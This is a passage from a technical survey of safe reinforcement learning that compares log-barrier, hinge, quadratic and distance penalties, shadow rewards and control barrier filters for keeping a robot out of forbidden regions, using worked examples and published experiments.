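Zhang and colleagues also apply the log barrier to an agent with several tasks, each with a required return. They remark that the optimal policy will meet all the requirements "for large enough penalty c", but any c above zero is enough if at least one policy exceeds every requirement. Such a policy has a finite penalty, while any policy that does not exceed them all has an infinite one. If no policy exceeds every requirement, the penalty is infinite for all policies, and changing c does not help. Zhang and colleagues did not test the remark, since their experiments use two other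 risks, variance and divergence from a reference behaviour.

Raising c leaves more slack below the limit, which helps when the exposure is only an estimate. In the two-route example, the slack is c/40, so if the estimate is 0.005 too low, the robot's true exposure exceeds the limit unless c is at least 0.2.

A large c can also reduce return when the best route is well within the limit. Suppose the short route has an exposure of only 0.02, and the limit is 0.05. Each unit of extra exposure now adds 200 to the return. For c up to 6, the robot takes the short route every time and loses no return. At c = 7, it takes the long route in a quarter of the runs, and its return falls from 10 to 9.

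Because c has the same unit as return, a value that works in one task is of little use in another. The scale of c differed greatly even within one experiment by Chehade and colleagues. They set δ = 1 and applied the barrier to the hit probability, so the penalty was infinite only for a policy that enters the region in every run. When they chose one source policy for a whole run by its return, which was between about 0.3 and 2.3, values of c from 0 to 2 covered the full trade-off. When they chose again at every step, using learned estimates of future return that can reach 100,000, the behaviour changed at values around 10,000.

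Since the loss is at most c, we could set c to an acceptable loss from the start. *Interior-point methods*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook, says this works only for small problems with good starting points and moderate accuracy. The usual method solves a series of problems, dividing c by about 10 to 20 each time and starting each search from the previous solution.

A smaller c narrows the peak at the optimum, so a step of a given size is more likely to overshoot it. In the two-route example, the second derivative of the weighted penalty at the optimum is c/slack², which is 1,600 at c = 1 and 16,000 at c = 0.1. Liu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their experiments, where a smaller c could give higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence.

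### Linear, hinge and quadratic penalties

Three simpler penalties, each with a weight k, are alternatives to the log barrier. The *linear* penalty is k d(U), so it applies to any time in the region. The *hinge* penalty is k times any exposure above δ, and the *quadratic* penalty is k times the square of that excess. The table shows the best blend of the two routes under each.

| Penalty | Weight | Exposure | Return |
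|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Linear | 41 | 0 | 6 |
| Hinge | 39 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Hinge | 41 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Quadratic | 1,000 | 0.07 | 8.8 |
| Quadratic | 10,000 | 0.052 | 8.08 |
| Log barrier | 0.4 | 0.04 | 7.6 |
| Log barrier | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 7.9 |

With the linear penalty, the robot always takes the short route when k is below 40, which gives it twice the allowed exposure. When k is above 40, it never takes the short route and leaves the whole tolerance unused. At exactly 40, every blend of the two routes scores 6, so the objective doesn't favour the best blend within the limit over the others.

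*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that such ties are a general problem. A fixed multiplier turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, which always has a deterministic policy among its best. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, then some of the policies that are best under the multiplier don't solve it. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) also construct a problem whose optimal policy no linear combination of the rewards can induce.

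Jumps can also happen without ties. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit on sin x. The penalised solution violates the limit for every weight below 1 and reduces sin x to zero for every weight above 1. Their objective is not convex, and no weight gives the right answer.

Ramirez and colleagues object, as Ray and colleagues do, that nobody knows beforehand which weight matches a given limit. In their example, searching for a weight that would remove half of a neural network's parameters took seven training runs. They also argue that lowering a weight relaxes a safety requirement but looks like routine tuning. They do accept fixed weights for soft preferences. Both objections apply less to the log barrier because its formula contains δ, so relaxing the limit requires a visible change to δ.

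The hinge penalty is exact in this example for any k above 40, so Zhang and colleagues' condition that the weight be large enough would be correct for a hinge. The quadratic penalty always leaves some excess, here 20/k, because its slope is zero at the limit and only a violation makes the slope large enough to offset the gain in return. *CSPO* (2026) gives the general rule that smooth penalties such as the quadratic usually match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can match it at a finite weight. It adds that the large weights needed in practice can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too cautious.

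Quadratic and hinge penalties are both used to enforce limits on occupancy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty for its main method and finds the hinge better suited to analyzing non-smooth problems.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) contrasts penalty methods, which approach the limit from outside by allowing violations but punishing them more and more, with barrier methods, which approach it from strictly inside. In the table, returns approach 8 from above with the quadratic penalty and from below with the log barrier.

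If we could compute exposure exactly, a hinge with a large enough weight k would be better than any log barrier, because it loses no return. But the hinge's slope jumps from zero to k at the limit, so the best policy under it often sits exactly there, and any underestimate of exposure then hides a violation. The log barrier can lose up to c of the return, but it leaves some slack below the limit. It also avoids the hinge's worst failure, in which k is below the constraint's unknown Lagrange multiplier and the penalty doesn't hold the agent near the limit at all.

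### Starting over the limit, and a tolerance of zero

The log barrier is undefined for a policy whose exposure is at or above δ, and an untrained agent may well start with such a policy. For example, a robot that initially takes the short route every time has a slack of −0.05, which has no real logarithm. The slope formula for the barrier's force, c/slack, still gives a value of −20c, but the sign is wrong. A program that applies the formula without checking the slack would push the robot towards more exposure.

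Boyd and Vandenberghe use a preliminary stage to find a starting point strictly inside the limits. For one forbidden region, we can train the agent only to minimise exposure, ignoring the task, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Once the exposure drops below δ, training with the barrier can begin. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) instead changes the barrier, continuing the curve as a straight line from just inside the limit.

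The preliminary stage can also show that no policy can meet the limit. If every run starts on the wet patch and the robot needs at least three steps to leave it, every policy has an exposure of at least 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.030, at γ = 0.99, so none can meet a tolerance of 0.02. If the tolerance exactly equals the minimum exposure, some policies meet the limit, but none has any slack, so the barrier is infinite for all of them.

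A tolerance of zero always has this problem. Exposure cannot be negative, so the slack −d(U) is at most zero. The long route satisfies the limit and is the correct solution to the constrained problem, but both routes have an infinite barrier penalty.

A small positive tolerance avoids the infinity and can still keep the robot off the wet floor entirely. With δ = 0.001, the weighted penalty has a slope of c/0.001 at zero exposure. If c is 0.04 or more, this slope is at least 40 and the robot takes only the long route. A linear penalty, which is identical to the hinge at δ = 0, gives the same result with any weight above 40. With either penalty, the designer has to know, or find by trial, how much return the robot could gain from each unit of exposure.

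## How the barrier changes the reward for each step

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that each step has a fixed reward. Under the log barrier, the penalty for a step on the wet floor depends on how much slack the policy has left, which in turn depends on what the robot does in all its other runs. One approach is to solve directly for the occupancy measure. The other is to recalculate the penalty for a step in U each time the policy changes, which gives a *shadow reward* that standard algorithms can use.

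### Why the Bellman equation fails

Many algorithms choose actions with the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the highest expected return from s onwards:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The best action depends only on the next reward and the values of the states that may follow, not on the robot's behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork where crossing a wet patch would add 0.2 to the policy's expected return and 0.0075 to its exposure. The tolerance is 0.05 and c is 0.4. If the policy otherwise stays dry, crossing cuts the slack from 0.05 to 0.0425, and the weighted penalty rises by 0.4 × log(0.05/0.0425), or 0.065, so the robot should cross. If the policy already has an exposure of 0.04 from another patch, crossing cuts the slack from 0.01 to 0.0025 and the penalty rises by 0.55, so the robot should stay dry. The fork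 has the same rewards and next states in both cases, so no function V(s) can give the right action in both.

Giving the robot a memory of its run does not help, because exposure is an average over all runs and the other patch may lie on a route that this run never takes.

Zhang and colleagues note the same failure for older risk measures, which replace the expectation in the value function with a more cautious quantity. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, add that the best policy may have to randomise, which rules out standard methods that learn action values and take the highest-valued action. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) also warns that an equivalent fixed reward may not exist.

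As the previous section showed, a constant penalty on exposure comes close to matching the barrier. But we need the solution's slack to calculate that penalty, and different policies can score equally under it.

### Solving for the occupancy

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues make the occupancy measure the unknown, which removes the need for a Bellman equation. They use the name *caution* for any risk ρ that depends on the policy's long-run occupancy, and they solve

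maximise J − c ρ(d) over all d ≥ 0 that satisfy the flow equation.

If ρ is convex, as the barrier is, the problem is convex. Dividing the solution by its total for each state gives the policy, which may be random.

If the transition probabilities were known and there were few states, a standard convex solver could solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues instead assume a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state and reward. Their algorithm keeps a table λ(s, a) of estimated discounted visit counts, which should equal d(s, a)/(1 − γ), and a multiplier v(s) for each state. When the table has more visits to a state than arrivals there could account for, v(s) rises and pushes those counts down, which moves the table towards satisfying the flow equation.

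The algorithm starts from a uniform table and repeats four steps:

1. Scale the table to sum to one, mix in a small uniform share so that every pair has some chance, and draw a pair (s, a). Draw a starting state separately.
2. Ask the simulator for a next state s′ and a reward.
3. Let w be λ(s, a) divided by the probability of drawing that pair. Raise v(s) by αw, lower v(s′) by αγw and lower the price of the drawn starting state by α, where α is a step size. Keep all prices within a fixed range.
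4. Take the reward plus γv(s′) − v(s), divide by the probability of drawing the pair, and use the result as the gradient for that pair. Subtract c times the derivative of ρ from the gradient of every pair. Multiply each table entry by the exponential of its gradient times a second step size β, then rescale the table to its correct total.

Step 4 also subtracts two constants. They shift all gradients equally on average, so the rescaling cancels their effect. At the end, the average of all the tables gives the policy.

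For the barrier, the derivative of ρ is (1 − γ)/(δ − d(U)) for pairs inside U and zero for the rest. Step 4 therefore shrinks every entry in U by the same factor, and by more when the slack δ − d(U) is smaller.

Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. To bring the expected gap below ε, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to

S A log(S A) (1 + 2cσ)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

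where σ is the largest size that any derivative of ρ can reach. The growth with S and A is nearly linear, which is the best possible for ordinary reinforcement learning too. Caution adds only the factor (1 + 2cσ)².

The proof needs σ to be finite, but for the barrier it is not, because the condition covers every table with the correct total, including tables that put all their visits in U. Zhang and colleagues list the barrier as their first example of a caution risk, but they check the condition only for other examples. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the occupancy is from a reference. Its derivative also goes to infinity, but only logarithmically, so putting a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ under every entry keeps σ at about 0.36 when γ = 0.99. The same floor under the barrier's slack would give a σ of 10¹³.

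A more realistic floor still requires a lot of samples. With c = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, keeping the slack above 0.01 gives σ = 1 and multiplies the number of samples by about 3. A floor of 0.001 multiplies it by 81, and a floor of 0.0001 by more than 6,500.

The published algorithm has no step to enforce such a floor, and it may start with no slack. In the uniform table, exposure is the share of states that lie in U. On a grid of 100 squares, six forbidden squares give an exposure of 0.06, which already exceeds a tolerance of 0.05.

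The exposure in the table can also differ from the exposure of the policy extracted from it, because the final table satisfies the flow equation only approximately. The theorem limits the total error in the flow equation to (1 − γ)ε/(1 + cσ). This error can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) as it carries through later steps, but converting counts to shares divides it by the same factor, so the two exposures can differ by up to the original limit. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and cσ = 0.4, that is about 0.007, which is most of a slack of 0.01.

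Zhang and colleagues tested two other risks on a 10 × 10 grid with four moves. In the first test, an agent penalised for variance in its rewards took a route away from the squares with the worst rewards. Over 100 simulated runs, its average return was similar to that of an agent without the penalty, and its variance was lower. In the second, they trained a policy with a reward of −5 in a dangerous area, then changed that reward to 0 and altered the dynamics. A new agent with a KL penalty for departing from the old behaviour kept away from the area, while one without the penalty did not. This shows that an occupancy penalty can keep an agent out of a place that its reward no longer discourages. Neither test has a hard limit, so they give little evidence of how the algorithm would behave with a barrier. Zhang and colleagues leave continuous spaces to future work, since the algorithm needs a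 table entry for every state-action pair.

### The charge on a step inside the region

A gradient method can optimize the policy directly because each update changes it only slightly. If a small update raises the exposure d(U) by Δ, the barrier term c log(δ − d(U)) falls by about Δ × c/(δ − d(U)). For that update, the barrier therefore acts as a fixed penalty of c/(δ − d(U)) per unit of exposure.

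Exposure is made up of single steps. A step inside U at time t adds (1 − γ)γᵗ to the exposure of its run, so its share of the price is γᵗ × (1 − γ)c/(δ − d(U)). Rewards at time t also carry the weight γᵗ. The barrier therefore has the same effect as replacing the reward with

- r(s, a) − (1 − γ)c/(δ − d(U)), if s is in U,
- r(s, a), if s is outside U.

If we measure return as (1 − γ)J, the average reward per discounted step, and rescale c to match, the factor 1 − γ disappears and the penalty is c/(δ − d(U)). Code that keeps c in units of J still needs the factor. For example, with γ = 0.99, c = 0.4 and a slack δ − d(U) of 0.01, the correct penalty is 0.4 per step, but a program that omits the factor would give a penalty of 40.

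Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic*, give the general rule. For any differentiable function F of the visit counts, the shadow reward of a state and action is the derivative of F with respect to their count. If θ stands for the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, then

∇F = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

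where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of shadow rewards after taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The formula follows from the chain rule. It is the usual policy gradient with the shadow reward in place of r, so existing policy-gradient algorithms can use it. Within one update the charge is constant and Q satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation for the current policy. After the update, both the charge and Q have to be calculated again. Lin and colleagues use the term pseudo-reward for the same quantity, and Milosevic and Scherf speak of a local or intrinsic reward.

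Steps outside U are not penalized, but their Q-values include penalties from later steps. Suppose an action commits the robot to crossing the wet patch 20 to 29 steps later. A penalty of 0.4 per step then lowers the action's Q-value by about 3.1.

### Eight policies in a row

The example with a short route (return 10) and a long dry one (return 6) shows how the penalty changes during training. Let c be 0.4 and γ be 0.99. Each unit of exposure adds 40 to the return, or 0.40 for each discounted step inside U. The policy is the probability of taking the short route. Each update raises that probability by 0.45 percentage points for every unit by which 40 exceeds the current penalty per unit of exposure.

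| Updates so far | Runs on the short route | Slack | Charge per step in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0500 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 14.4% | 0.0356 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 27.3% | 0.0227 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 37.4% | 0.0126 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 41.1% | 0.0089 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 0.0111 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 40.7% | 0.0093 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 39.3% | 0.0107 | 0.38 |

At first the penalty is 0.08 for a step that is worth 0.40, so the robot takes the short route more often. By the fourth update the penalty is above 0.40, and the robot takes the short route less often. The slack then grows, the penalty drops below 0.40, and the robot starts taking the short route more often again. These swings shrink until the robot takes the short route 40 per cent of the time, with a slack of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.40.

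If the updates are twice as large, the policy never settles. The probability rises from 0 to 28.8 per cent and then to 47.8 per cent, which leaves a slack of only 0.0022. The penalty then jumps to 1.8 per step, the next update returns the probability to zero, and the cycle repeats.

Fully solving the problem for each new shadow reward is even riskier. At a penalty of 0.08, the short route scores about 9.2 and the long one 6, so the best policy takes the short route every time, at twice the allowed exposure. Zahavy and colleagues and *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) reduce such jumps by computing the shadow reward from the average occupancy of all the policies so far. But after one long-route policy and one short-route policy, the average exposure is 0.05, where the slack is zero and the barrier's penalty is infinite. With a barrier, each new policy would therefore need a smaller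 weight than a plain average gives it.

### The safe-navigation experiment

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built the shadow reward into an *actor-critic* algorithm, which trains a critic model to estimate Q and an actor model to choose actions. Their algorithm is for teams of agents but also works for one. In each round, the agent collects a batch of runs and counts its discounted visits to each state and action. It calculates the shadow reward from those counts, adjusts the critic towards the new Q-values, and updates the actor with a policy-gradient step. In a team, each agent also averages its critic with those of its neighbours.

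The single-agent test has an agent that starts at the bottom left of a square and has to reach a goal at the upper right, with an unsafe area in between. It can move in four directions or stay where it is, for at most 50 steps. The actor and critic are neural networks with two layers of 64 units each. Let N be the expected discounted number of steps in the unsafe area, which is d(U)/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues maximised

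J − z (N − 0.001)²,

with z = 0 for no penalty and larger values for a stronger one.

This is a quadratic penalty rather than a log barrier, and its shadow reward subtracts 2z(N − 0.001) from each step in the unsafe area. At z = 10, the deduction is about 20 per step when N is 1, about 2 when N is 0.1, and 0.18 when N is 0.01. It shrinks as the agent gets safer, whereas the barrier's deduction never falls below (1 − γ)c/δ. If N drops below 0.001, the agent earns a bonus of up to 0.02 for each unsafe step, which is probably too small to matter here but would matter with a larger limit.

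Zhang and colleagues show the occupancy as heat maps. At the start of training, the agent spreads its time almost evenly over the paths between start and goal, some of which cross the unsafe area. By epoch 28 (an epoch is normally 1,000 runs), the agent's path still crosses the unsafe area with z = 0 but goes around it with z = 10. The map of the penalty's shadow reward is strongly negative in the unsafe area and zero elsewhere.

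The occupancy was estimated on a grid of 200 × 200 cells covering the square. A batch of 10 runs gives at most 500 visits, far too few to estimate each of the 40,000 cells separately. This penalty doesn't need those separate estimates because it depends only on the total occupancy of the unsafe area. The log barrier has the same advantage, since computing its penalty requires only d(U).

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn from a reward that changes with its own occupancy, but weaker evidence that the reward needed to change. With a limit of 0.001 discounted steps, the best policy avoids the area almost completely, and a large enough fixed penalty would produce the same path. A harder test would let the agent spend some time in the area, as in the two-route example, where no fixed penalty selects the right policy.

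### Whether training reaches the best policy

The barrier objective has no suboptimal local maxima as a function of the occupancy, but training adjusts the policy, and the objective is generally not concave in the policy. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) studies such problems, which are convex in a variable that the learner can change only indirectly.

Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that policies with a separate probability for each state and action have no false peaks either. For any concave function F of the occupancy,

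best F − current F ≤ κ × G.

G is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for a move to any other policy. If G is zero, the current policy is the best.

A concave function lies below its tangent, so the gap on the left is at most the gap in expected return with the shadow reward fixed at its current value. With a fixed reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, for which an inequality of this type was already known.

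The factor κ can be very large. It depends on the share of discounted time that the best policy for the current shadow reward spends in each state. Dividing each share by the state's probability under a reference distribution, which must give every state some probability, produces a set of ratios, and κ is the largest of them times 1/(1 − γ). On a floor of 10,000 cells with a uniform reference and γ = 0.99, κ approaches a million if the robot spends nearly all its discounted time at the charger, and a small predicted improvement then guarantees very little.

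The log barrier satisfies this inequality at every policy with positive slack, because it is concave and differentiable there. A guarantee on how fast training converges needs more. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, set out the conditions for large problems, in which a model with m parameters approximates the occupancy:

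- The model must be able to represent the true occupancy.
- The policy's parameters and its occupancy must match one to one around each point, which holds for a table of probabilities but is hard to establish for neural networks.
- The gradient of F must stay below a fixed bound and must not change faster than a fixed rate.

Under these conditions, a simple policy-gradient method gets within ε of the best value of the concave objective using a number of samples that grows as m/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many samples. For problems small enough for a table, Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, had reached a rate of 1/ε², so halving the error takes only four times as many.

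The log barrier fails the condition on the gradient because its gradient grows as 1/slack and changes at a rate of 1/slack², and neither has an upper limit. The 2021 actor-critic paper also requires a bounded gradient for its proof, as does *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the condition as standard.

Lin and colleagues (November 2026) remove a different obstacle, the assumption that the agent already visits every part of the environment. Their algorithms explore, and need about 1/ε⁴ runs, or 1/ε² if they reuse old data, with an additional error that depends on the type of policy. But they require F to be smooth even at tables that no policy can produce. They also write F as a sum of separate functions, one for the occupancy at each time step. A barrier on the exposure of a whole run can't be split up this way, because it is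 the logarithm of a total over time steps. Their framework could express a separate limit for each step, which is a stricter requirement.

We could repair the convergence proofs by showing that training stays away from the limit, but the step size this requires can make training very slow. If no update lowers the objective, the slack cannot fall to zero. In the two-route example, the long route has an objective of 4.80, and no policy within the limit has a return above 8. Every later policy must then satisfy 8 + 0.4 log(slack) ≥ 4.80, which keeps the slack above 0.0003. At that slack, the gradient changes almost 900 times as fast as at the best policy, so a step size that is safe everywhere would be very small. When gradients are estimated from samples, an update can also lower the objective by chance. Ni and Kamgarpour identify the choice of step size as the main difficulty in keeping log-barrier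 training inside its limits.

The barrier satisfies the condition on the gradient if we replace the logarithm with its tangent line below some small slack ε₀, much like the straight-line extension in the previous section. The gradient of the weighted penalty then never exceeds c/ε₀ and never changes faster than c/ε₀². The objective is still concave, so the best policy is the same as before if its slack is larger than ε₀. With c = 0.4 and ε₀ = 0.001, the gradient can rise to 400, ten times the 40 that the two-route example needs. The penalty is finite beyond the limit, so a policy can cross the limit during training, but each step inside U then lowers its reward by 4.

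## Close to the limit versus close to the region

This section calls the log barrier on exposure the exposure barrier. Its penalty grows as a policy's exposure, which is an average over all its runs, approaches the tolerance δ. It does not grow as the robot approaches the wet floor. A *distance barrier* does, because it adds a penalty of −log h(s) to every step, where h(s) is the distance from state s to the forbidden region. The two are easy to confuse because both go to infinity at a boundary, which is δ for the exposure barrier and the edge of the forbidden region for the distance barrier.

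A robot that spends its whole run driving one millimetre outside the edge of the wet patch has an exposure of 0. At a tolerance of 0.05, its penalty is 3.0, the same as for a robot that stays in the far corner. The shortest way round a hazard usually follows its edge, so an agent with perfect steering and an exposure barrier will tend to drive along the edge.

### Twenty per cent of the time beside the edge

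Suppose the robot spends 20 per cent of its discounted time driving along the edge at some intended distance. At each of these steps, its true position is off by an independent, normally distributed sideways error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. At an intended distance of 0.1 m, the robot is inside the region whenever the error towards it exceeds one standard deviation, which happens with probability 0.159. The exposure is therefore 0.2 × 0.159, or 0.032.

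| Intended distance | Chance of being inside, per step | Exposure | Charge per step inside | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 15.9% | 0.032 | 55c | 4.00 |
| 0.2 m | 2.3% | 0.0046 | 22c | 3.09 |
| 0.3 m | 0.13% | 0.0003 | 20c | 3.00 |

The charge is c/(δ − d(U)), with δ = 0.05 and return measured as an average per discounted step. Moving from 0.1 m to 0.2 m lowers the weighted penalty by 0.91c, and moving any farther lowers it by less than another 0.1c in total. Any caution the robot learns here comes from steps when it accidentally entered the region.

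The barrier becomes infinite at an intended distance of 0.067 m, where the exposure reaches 0.05. This minimum distance is 0.67 standard deviations of the steering error, so it shrinks as the error shrinks. With an error of 0.01 m, the robot could drive 7 mm from the edge. This is dangerous because the error may grow after training. A robot that drives 0.1 m from the edge with an error of 0.05 m has an exposure of 0.0046. If the floor becomes slippery and the error rises to 0.2 m, the exposure rises to 0.062, which exceeds the limit.

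The hit probability can still be high 0.2 m from the region. A robot that spends 20 steps per run at that distance enters the region at least once in 37 per cent of runs.

### An arm that skims the pillars

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured how much room an agent leaves when its reward penalises only contact. A simulated robot arm has to move its hand to a goal past two upright pillars, each 30 mm in radius. The policy observes the hand's position and velocity and the goal, but not the pillars, which stand in nearly the same place every time and drift by up to 15 mm. The hand can pass through a pillar, but each step inside one is penalised by 0.2, on top of a 0.05 penalty for every step. A second version of the reward adds a penalty for being near a pillar, which is 1.5 at the surface and falls to zero 80 mm away.

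Hao trained 30 policies with a distance term in the reward and 30 without it, then tested each policy on 50 goals. On average, the hand's closest approach to the pillars was 9.6 mm without the distance term and 47.9 mm with it. At the training radius, both groups reached the goal without a collision in more than 92 per cent of runs. When Hao enlarged the pillars to 55 mm, the rate fell to 9.5 per cent without the distance term and 89.4 per cent with it.

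A larger contact penalty hardly helped. At 5 per step, 25 times the original, the clearance was 9.9 mm, and at 10 per step it was 17.3 mm. An exposure barrier makes the same kind of change when the slack shrinks, since it raises the penalty for steps inside the region and leaves the penalty outside at zero. Hao did not test an exposure barrier or any other constrained method, and tried only these two larger penalties at length. Still, the results are fairly strong evidence that a higher penalty for entry does not reliably produce a margin. Hazards in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark also carry no penalty until the robot touches them.

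### Charging for distance

The distance barrier depends only on the current state, so it is an ordinary reward. The Bellman equation holds, and the penalty for each state stays fixed as the policy changes. With h in metres, −log h is 2.3 at 0.1 m, 1.6 at 0.2 m and 1.2 at 0.3 m, so the distance barrier still pushes the robot away at distances where the exposure barrier has almost no effect.

The plain formula has two defects. Beyond 1 m it is negative, so it rewards the robot for moving further away. Inside the region it is undefined, which matters if steering errors can carry the robot there. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) corrects the first defect by shifting and tilting the barrier so that its lowest value is zero at a chosen safe point. It corrects the second by replacing the logarithm close to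 the edge with a function that stays finite beyond the edge. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) uses a quadratic curve for that part, so the gradient is still useful when a walking robot breaks a limit.

The steepness of the barrier cost is a problem even with these repairs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues note that a controller evaluates the cost only once per time step, so the cost can jump when the robot moves near the edge, and the networks' weights may then diverge. In their Safety Gym comparison, two standard algorithms trained on the barrier cost produced no usable policy after several attempts.

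A distance term also doesn't specify how much crossing is acceptable. If the term is finite and the reward for crossing is large enough, the agent will cross, so the designer again has to find a weight by trial and error. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a penalty that rises steeply near contact, but states that it gives no formal guarantee. *Off-Policy Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based Constrained Robust Optimal Control* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a penalty that is infinite at the boundary keeps a system inside its limits, but assumes known dynamics and a known bound on disturbances.

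### Limiting the speed of approach

A *control barrier function* restricts actions instead of charging for them. It is a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, and every action has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −η h(s),

where η > 0 is a constant that the designer chooses. If h is distance and η is 1 per second, a robot 0.2 m from the wet patch may approach it at no more than 0.2 m/s, and at 0.1 m the limit is 0.1 m/s. The distance can then shrink exponentially but never reach zero. A *safety filter* enforces the condition by replacing any action that breaks it with the closest one that satisfies it.

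Driving parallel to the edge leaves h unchanged, so it satisfies the condition at any distance. A control barrier function therefore also allows the robot to skirt the region, although it ensures that the robot approaches the edge slowly.

The definition also requires that every safe state have an action satisfying the condition, and plain distance often fails this requirement. With η = 5 per second, a robot 0.2 m from the edge may approach at 1 m/s. If it can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 m to stop, so no command can keep it from crossing the edge. A valid h has to include the stopping distance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes finding such a function for limited controls as the main difficulty, harder than using it afterwards.

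In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) train a policy to satisfy the condition over six predicted steps instead of one. On a simulated robot that steers by acceleration, their policy avoided collisions in all 96 test runs. Their reimplementation of CBF-RL, an earlier method designed for robots whose velocity can change instantly, did so in 68 per cent.

In that simpler setting, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) compared a filter with a reward in *CBF-RL*. A point robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, and they tested each policy in 1,000 new layouts. With only a penalty for collisions, the robot succeeded in 51.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward term that penalised proposed actions for breaking the barrier condition raised this to 91.9 per cent. With a filter that corrected actions during training and testing, success was 98.8 per cent, but it fell to 38.7 per cent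 when they removed the filter after training, because the policy had learned to rely on its corrections. Training with both the reward term and the filter gave 99.0 per cent with the filter kept in testing and 92.7 per cent without it.

### Twenty moving obstacles

Obstacles that move unpredictably make h uncertain. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, simulated a wheeled robot in a 12 m square with 20 moving discs, each 0.4 m in radius. The discs did not make way for the robot and could swerve suddenly. At each step, the policy proposes a command and chooses a risk level and an extra safety margin for each of the three nearest discs. A filter then finds the closest command that satisfies a cautious form of the barrier condition, which must hold on average over the worst outcomes. The risk level determines which outcomes count as the worst.

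Each result comes from 10 independent repetitions of 50 runs:

| Method | Reached the goal without collision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.2% |
| BarrierNet, a trained filter that ignores uncertainty in the discs' motion | 83.2% |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% |
| DiffCVaR with a fixed margin | 85.4% |
| DiffCVaR with fixed risk levels | 92.0% |

The adjustable margin contributed more than the adjustable risk. The theory does not guarantee the measured success, because the settings allow so much risk per step that the lower bound on the probability of a collision-free run falls close to zero within a few seconds. The simulator supplied the true distribution of the discs' movements, which a real robot would have to estimate. Wang and colleagues report an average time to the goal of 6.9 seconds in one comparison and 14.4 in another, so it is hard to tell how much caution slows the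 robot.

### Enlarging the region

The simplest way to add a margin is to extend U by a fixed distance and compute the exposure to the larger region. An earlier section used this to catch crossings between time steps, but it also lets the exposure barrier respond before the agent enters U itself. In the steering example, adding 0.1 m moves every row of the table outwards by 0.1 m. The closest possible path is then 0.167 m from the edge of U instead of 0.067 m, and the exposure to U on that path is about 0.009.

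*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for cars merging onto a motorway. It counts a violation whenever another vehicle is closer than a margin, because short simulations produce enough near misses to measure but too few collisions.

Tightening the tolerance has a different effect from enlarging the region. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the cost limit during learning and shows that a larger margin reduces both violations and reward. In the steering example, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.04 moves the closest allowed path from 0.067 m to only 0.084 m from the region. A tolerance of about 0.009 would match the effect of enlarging the region, but only for this steering error. If the error halves, the enlarged region still keeps the robot 0.134 m away,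 while the 0.009 tolerance allows it within 0.084 m.

### What each method has to know

| Method | Needed in training | Needed once trained |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure barrier | A detector of entry | Nothing more |
| Enlarged region | A detector that triggers at the margin | Nothing more |
| Distance term in the reward | The distance to U | Nothing more |
| Control barrier filter | A valid h and the dynamics | Both, at every step |

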